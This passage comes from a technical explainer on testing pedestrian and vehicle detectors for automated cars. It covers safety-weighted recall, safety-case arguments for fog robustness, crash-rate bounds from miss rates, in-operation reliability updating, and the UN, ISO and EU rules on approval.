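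The pass mark is sometimes too strict. If four detectors have a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses the sign, μ is 0.72 and the scenario fails, although a car with any of the first four would have detected the sign. In rain it is too lenient, because the study still uses the dry stopping distance. Its formula gives 50.7 metres for wet asphalt (f = 0.25), so a detector that becomes confident at 30 metres passes even though the car could no longer stop in time. The study also had no car brake in response to the detectors, since the simulated car moved at constant speed and a person drove the real one.

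### Recall weighted by danger

Plain recall gives a pedestrian 80 metres away the same weight as one just in front of the car. The usual selection of test cases can make this worse. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) criticises the "reasonable" subset of a standard pedestrian dataset because it can leave out safety-critical pedestrians, including one directly in front of the car.

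Safety-weighted metrics give each pedestrian a weight that reflects the danger of missing her. Lyssenko (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, began with distance alone. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, add the time to a possible collision. They compute every position that the pedestrian could reach within a given time, and every position that the car could reach along its planned corridor. The earliest time t at which the two areas overlap is the worst-case time to collision. For a pedestrian at distance d, the weight is

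κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3, with κ_c = 1 − (t/t_max)² and κ_d = 1 − (d/d_max)².

The collision part is zero beyond t_max, and the distance part is zero beyond d_max. The distance part is included because a slow car can reach only a small area, so the collision part may rate a pedestrian right beside the car as harmless, even though the car could speed up.

A team can use these weights to compute a weighted recall, which is the total weight of the pedestrians found divided by the total weight of all pedestrians. Suppose the limits are 5 seconds and 50 metres. A pedestrian at 10 metres and 1 second then has a weight of 0.96, and one at 40 metres and 4 seconds has a weight of 0.36. A detector that misses only the first has a weighted recall of 0.27, and one that misses only the second has 0.73, while plain recall is 0.50 for both. But three misses at 40 metres and 4 seconds count more than one at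 10 metres and 1 second, so for a safety requirement it is better to set a separate minimum recall for the pedestrians in most danger.

Lyssenko and colleagues report their results in that form. They call a pedestrian critical if the pedestrian is within 20 metres and less than 1.7 seconds from a possible collision. In training, they used κ to increase the penalty for poor detection of endangered pedestrians. For the detector FCOS, average precision stayed almost the same (0.476 before, 0.474 after), while recall for critical pedestrians rose from 0.918 to 0.950. The test data contained only 159 critical pedestrians, so the retrained detector found about five more of them, which could be due to chance. A third version, trained with a different setting, shows the value of the split more clearly. Its average precision was only 2 points below the original's, but its recall for critical pedestrians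 was 9 points lower, which means it missed about 14 more of them.

Each of the three test designs can use this split:

- In a stratified test, the team computes recall for the critical pedestrians in each slice. They made up about 2% of all pedestrians in the data of Lyssenko and colleagues. At that rate, a fog slice needs about 1,400 pedestrians to contain even the minimum of 29 critical ones for a floor of 0.90.
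- In a shifted test, the team has to keep the definition of "critical" fixed. People drive more slowly in fog, so weights based on the recorded speed would make foggy streets look less dangerous. The team can instead compute them for one standard speed.
- In a contrastive test, the weights are the same in both versions of a scene, because fog changes neither the positions nor the speeds. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians in the matched scenes are critical, and fog costs the detector 8 of them and gains it none. Recall then falls by 8 points for this group and by only 3 points overall. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 13 points, so the team needs more critical scenes to judge the 5-point limit.

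Other metrics also account for the severity of a collision. *EPSM* (2025) includes the probability that the pedestrian would die, which it estimates from the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age.

### Weights for another vehicle and planner

Critics can object that such weights suit only one vehicle. The limits of 1.7 seconds and 20 metres assume a speed of at most 30 miles per hour and a certain braking time. On wet asphalt, a car at that speed needs about 50 metres to stop, so many of the people it could hit would be outside the critical zone. Suitable weights also depend on the planner, because one that slows down near every crossing can tolerate later detections than one that keeps its speed. A software update can change how the planner behaves.

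Simple weights may be good enough. Weighting average precision by nearness requires no knowledge of the planner, yet it had the strongest correlation with collisions in the experiment by Schreier and colleagues. For both detectors that Lyssenko and colleagues trained, weighting by distance alone gave the same critical recall as the combined weight. Neither result is conclusive, because the first comes from a single planner and the second from 159 pedestrians. Distance-weighted average precision also correlated less well with the simulator's overall driving score, since it favours cautious cars that complete less of the route.

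The weights are also easy to recompute. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (2022) gives a method for calculating the zone of safety-critical obstacles under different safety requirements. If the team stores each pedestrian's position and speed with the test result, it can apply a new vehicle's braking distance without rerunning the detector. A supplier that sells one detector to several manufacturers can use the largest zone required for any of their vehicles.

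Recomputing a zone does not show how a particular planner reacts to a missing pedestrian, so some closed-loop tests are still necessary. The team can run them on scenes in which the detector had a long gap in detection close to the car, and should add a random sample of scenes rated harmless under the weights. If the car also drives unsafely in that sample, the weights omit something that matters to this planner.

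## Which robustness claims the three designs support

A reviewer who decides whether a car may drive in fog has to weigh recall on slices, on shifted data and on matched scenes, and perhaps the outcomes of simulated drives. Some of these results will conflict. The developer uses a safety case to explain what they show together and which doubts remain.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe on these roads", into narrower claims until test results can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that links each claim to the ones below it. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with separate boxes for claims, reasoning steps, assumptions and evidence. They also record doubts, called defeaters. A defeater can be evidence that a claim is false, such as low recall in new recordings, or a reason to distrust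 the evidence, such as test scenes that have leaked into the training data.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, follow John Rushby's suggestion that the inner steps of the argument should be deductive. For example, if recall in fog is at least 0.95 by day and 0.80 at night, and at most 20% of the foggy pedestrians appear at night, then overall recall in fog is at least 0.92. The conclusion follows necessarily from the three premises, so all the uncertainty is in the premises, where the team generalises from a sample.

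*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, lists what a team must show before it can generalise in this way. The test set must be able to reveal the relevant faults and must represent the conditions of use. The measured score must be related to the performance claimed and hold for inputs outside the sample, including those with unknown causes of failure. The paper warns that a test set is likely to have biases similar to those of the training data.

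The researchers also show how error counts can miss a fault. They trained a small network on street images and examined ten internal channels that respond to the lower half of a pedestrian's body. On 383 images from Munich, these channels were active in 80 to 85% of cases, but in only 5 to 25% after the researchers masked the lower halves. A count of missed pedestrians would not reveal this reliance on legs, so a team might not think to test enough people standing behind parked cars. However, the experiment does not show how many such people the network misses, and any good detector would probably use legs when they are visible.

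### The claim that fits each design

| Design | Claim it supports | Assumption behind the inference | What would defeat it | Wider claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Recall reaches a floor in a named condition, such as fog at home | The slice has the mix of light, distance and traffic that the vehicle will meet in that condition | More night scenes in use than in the test; wrong fog labels | Recall reaches the floor in every kind of fog |
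| Shifted | Recall reaches a stated value under a named departure from the training data, such as fog abroad | The new data represent the new conditions, and the training data contained nothing similar | Similar images in the pretraining data; different labelling rules | The detector copes with unfamiliar conditions in general |
| Contrastive | One factor, such as fog, changes recall by no more than a stated amount | The pairs differ only in that factor, and an artificial change affects the detector as a real one would | Traces of editing; a larger fall on real pairs | The detector finds enough pedestrians |

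Refuting a robustness claim with a failed test usually takes fewer assumptions than supporting one with a passed test. To support the claim that recall is at least 0.90 in all fog within the ODD, a team has to argue that its recordings represent all such fog, whereas finding clearly lower recall in one kind of fog within the ODD is enough to refute it.

### The fog requirement as one argument

The running requirement is that recall in fog must be at least 0.90 and at most 5 points lower than in clear weather. Suppose that one detector, trained on home recordings that include some fog, produced all the results in the earlier examples. The table gives each result with its 95% interval.

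| | Home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.90 in real fog | met: 0.92 (0.90 to 0.94) | missed: 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| Fall of at most 5 points in real fog | undecided: 3 points (0.8 to 5.2) | undecided: 6 points (3 to 9) |
| Fall of at most 5 points in artificial fog | met: 3 points (1.6 to 4.4) | not tested |

Results on the slice of pedestrians in fog support a claim of minimum performance in the domain the test data came from, as long as the share of these pedestrians who appear at night is no higher in deployment than in the test.

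The matched pairs support the 5-point limit, but only for artificial fog. The fall between the two slices was also 3 points, but 2 of those points came from darkness, so the agreement is partly coincidental and does not justify extending the result to real fog. The artificial fog may be harsher than the real fog, although the samples are too small to be sure.

The foreign result contradicts any claim that the detector meets the floor in fog everywhere. The requirement's wording leaves open whether the detector also violates it. If the ODD includes the foreign country and the floor applies to each country separately, the detector fails. If the floor applies to the average over all pedestrians in fog, and a share w of them are abroad, recall is 0.92 − 0.07w, which stays above 0.90 as long as w is no more than about 28%. An average would let good results at home make up for poor ones abroad,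 so the requirement should specify the places where the floor must hold separately.

The team should also examine the foreign result. If visibility in those images was below 100 metres, the requirement does not cover them. If the foreign annotators labelled half-hidden people whom the home annotators would have left out, some of the misses would not count at home. But even if the home rules excluded none of the 850 pedestrians found, they would have to exclude at least 56 of the 150 missed for recall to reach 0.90. The team can check this by relabelling the 150 under the home rules.

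### Narrower conditions, retraining or real pairs

The quickest response is to narrow the operating conditions by excluding fog abroad. The car can determine the country from satellite positioning, but it must also recognise fog and be able to stop safely or hand over to a driver when fog forms during a drive. The safety case must then also include a claim about how reliably the car recognises fog. If the car misses one foggy stretch in ten, it will drive through that stretch with a recall of about 0.85.

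Retraining on fog data from abroad may remove the weakness, but pedestrians used for training can't be reused in the final test. If the retrained detector has a measured recall of 0.92 abroad, the team needs about 710 new, independent pedestrians to bring the lower end of the confidence interval above 0.90. The team also has to repeat the tests at home, where the new detector may do worse than the old one.

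Real pairs, recorded with a dummy in clear weather and in fog, would resolve the doubt about artificial fog. If the detector lost and gained dummies at the same rates as it lost and gained pedestrians in the artificial pairs, about 470 independent pairs would be enough to establish the 5-point limit. But pairs recorded at home would not help with the detector's failure to meet the floor abroad. A company that wants to start at home could therefore exclude fog abroad, collect real pairs at home, and retrain before it expands.

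### Why passes cannot be added up

Suppose the retrained detector passes a stratified, a shifted and a contrastive test, each of which has a 5% chance of passing a detector that should fail. If the tests were independent, the chance of such a detector passing all three would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

But all three tests may miss the same errors. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the annotators, who all follow the same instructions, left out most of the pedestrians who are hard to see. Nearly any detector would then pass all three tests, so the chance that all three wrongly pass a detector is about 2%, or 160 times as high as if their errors were independent. More tests with the same annotators would hardly reduce it. It would be better to locate the pedestrians in one test by another method, such as lidar.

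Shared data cause a similar problem. A team may add artificial fog to its clear scenes and also compare the same clear scenes with its real fog slice. If the clear scenes are unusually easy, this affects both results. If they come from streets in the training data, memorised backgrounds may help the detector in both tests.

A pass means little if the team chose the threshold after seeing the result. In the stratified example, a team could turn a failure into a pass by switching from a two-sided to a one-sided limit, or by adjusting the visibility range or minimum size of the pedestrians who count. Suppose a detector that should fail has a 5% chance of passing under each of five definitions. If the outcomes are independent, it has a 23% chance of passing under at least one.

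Tests that a model passed before retraining don't count for the retrained model because of underspecification, which means that models trained the same way can score equally well on held-out data and still behave differently in other conditions. Owotogbe and colleagues add that evidence can go out of date when the production data or the conditions of use change. The test plan and the test data can be reused after retraining, unless the developers used the test results to guide the retraining.

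### From missed frames to crashes

A count of passes also ignores how much each result affects the vehicle. Salay and colleagues replace the count with a calculation in their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), which links vehicle-level claims about crashes to claims about errors in the perception component.

The link is the hazardous misperception pattern, which combines a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. For each pattern, the template limits the probability of a crash to

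exposure × misperception rate × crash rate.

Exposure is how often the situation occurs, the misperception rate is how often the errors occur in that situation, and the crash rate is how often those errors lead to a crash. The template splits the misperception rate according to conditions that affect perception, such as weather or lighting. A stratified test can supply the error rate for each condition.

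In the worked example, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The detector, PointPillars, processes ten lidar scans a second. Salay and colleagues conclude from calculations and simulation that a crash requires a 0.48-second gap in braking, or five frames. The tracker drops a car only after nine misses in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues measured the detector's miss rate for the car ahead on the KITTI dataset, separately for crowded scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres.

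| Scenes | Frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit (99% interval) | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

When each kind of scene is weighted by how often it occurs, the chance is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes make up less than 5% of the data and had the lower measured miss rate, but they account for 89% of that chance because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher rate. Testing more crowded scenes may therefore reduce the calculated risk more than improving the detector would.

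Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres and arrive at a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or about one crash in 5,000 kilometres. They pessimistically assume that there is a stopped car at every intersection and that 14 misses always lead to a crash. Even so, a limit this high would not persuade a reviewer that the car is safe.

The calculation is also optimistic because it treats misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector missed 1 in 1,000 stopped cars in every frame of the approach, the dangerous pattern would occur in at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated rate. Such repeated misses are another reason to record the longest run of missed frames.

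After retraining the detector, developers have to recompute the miss rates and the totals that depend on them, but the test data and the structure of the argument stay the same. A new tracker or weaker brakes would change how many misses it takes to cause a crash.

### Updating the estimates in operation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose updating a safety case with data from the road. A detector can first run in shadow mode, in which it processes real traffic but has no influence on the car. CUBICS divides the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and stores an estimate of the detector's reliability and its uncertainty for each. With r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimate E and the uncertainty u are

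E = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2),

where a is the initial guess, normally 0.5. If the situation is unclear, the method divides the evidence. When there is an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear weather, one missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 failures in fog and 0.2 in clear weather.

The researchers tested the updating only on synthetic data, simulating 5,000 cycles of operation in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true values and remained less certain in rare situations. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not that failures on the road satisfy them. The true situation was also always known in the simulation, so the researchers did not test how the calculation divides evidence between situations.

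In a separate study without simulated operation, Herd and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv12 on real images from BDD100K. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

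The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues class fog at dawn or dusk as a situation in which recall appears adequate but needs more testing, which seems too generous. If the 22 people are independent cases, they rule out a recall of 0.90, because a detector with that recall would practically never miss 17 of them. More data would show how low recall is, and whether the misses come from only a few images.

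Herd and colleagues also report that labelling the situation wrongly makes situations look more alike but does not lead to falsely precise estimates. However, their formulas appear to produce such estimates for rare situations. For example, the software might wrongly label about 1% of the people seen in clear daylight (42 people) as being in fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector found 27 of them, the labelling error would double the estimated recall in this fog to 0.50 and reduce its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

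CUBICS counts old and new observations equally, so good earlier results still raise the estimate for a detector whose performance has recently declined. The estimates don't cover situations that nobody has defined. In operation, they would also leave out misses that nobody noticed, as failure logs do.

### What the standards and the law require

AMLAS, a guidance document for machine learning in autonomous systems, sets out six stages for building a safety case for a learned component. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that the second stage covers both what the model must do and the range of conditions in which it must keep doing it. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for the triggering conditions that expose a weakness. Shahbeigi and colleagues object that neither document specifies a systematic and manageable way to identify the full range of degraded conditions.

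ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It also calls for an assurance argument, and developers still have to derive figures such as a minimum recall from their own vehicle's safety requirements.

The new UN rules on automated driving make the safety case central to approval. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum added identical rules to two international agreements. Countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 agreement, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this.

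Reports differ on when the rules will enter into force. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said in June that this would happen in about a month, but an official of the UN working party responsible for the rules told AFP that he expected it in January 2027.

The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and to monitor their vehicles after launch. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, so a team that relies on artificial fog has to justify it. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that the minimum recall it sets is high enough.

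The EU AI Act adds little for cars at present. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately robust, but Tamponi and colleagues point out that it sets no metrics or thresholds. It also does not apply directly to AI in vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval regulation, because Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts such systems from most of the Act's provisions. Instead, Article 107 obliges the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain further rules on vehicle approval.

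### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case justification

Some engineers and lawyers would prefer a standard that sets a fixed number, such as a recall of 0.90 in fog with visibility of 100 to 200 metres. Developers know the number before the test, so they cannot adjust it to fit the result. Buyers and regulators can also use it to compare products. Case-by-case figures can be flexible in ways that are hard for an outsider to check. In the lane-marking case study, for example, the engineers accepted a lower accuracy than one of their calculations had required. Tamponi and colleagues warn that vague general standards leave room for arbitrary choices and superficial compliance.

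Owotogbe and colleagues include standardised metrics and benchmark definitions, where available, among their requirements for robustness audits. They asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 such requirements, 41 of which received at least 75% favourable ratings. This shows broad support for common ways of measuring robustness, but it does not show whether practitioners would support common pass marks. No one has yet tested the requirements in real audits.

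The argument against a fixed limit on the miss rate is that the same rate can be harmless in one car and dangerous in another. In the ordinary scenes of the stopped-car example, the calculated chance of 14 or more misses is about 1 in 87,000 approaches. If the same detector were paired with a tracker that dropped the stopped car after three missed frames instead of nine, eight misses could be enough instead of 14, and the chance of that many is about 1 in 34. A single limit would be too strict for a car with the nine-frame tracker or far too lenient for one with the three-frame tracker.

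The UN rules follow the case-by-case approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft as built on a safety case instead of a single performance metric. Some countries may add more detail. China plans mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements for cars that drive themselves, including those in which a person must still take over on request, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

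Tamponi and colleagues propose a compromise in which general standards define principles and terms, while standards for each field list the relevant changes and suitable tests. For pedestrian detection, such a standard could specify how to measure visibility, which pedestrians count and how to compute the interval, and could require the team to register its minimum recall before testing. The team would calculate this minimum from the car's speed, brakes and tracker, using a method that a reviewer can repeat. This seems better than one number for all vehicles, because it prevents late changes to the threshold and still accounts for differences between cars. Regulators could also add a fixed lower limit for pedestrians within stopping distance, to guard against errors in the manufacturer's calculation.
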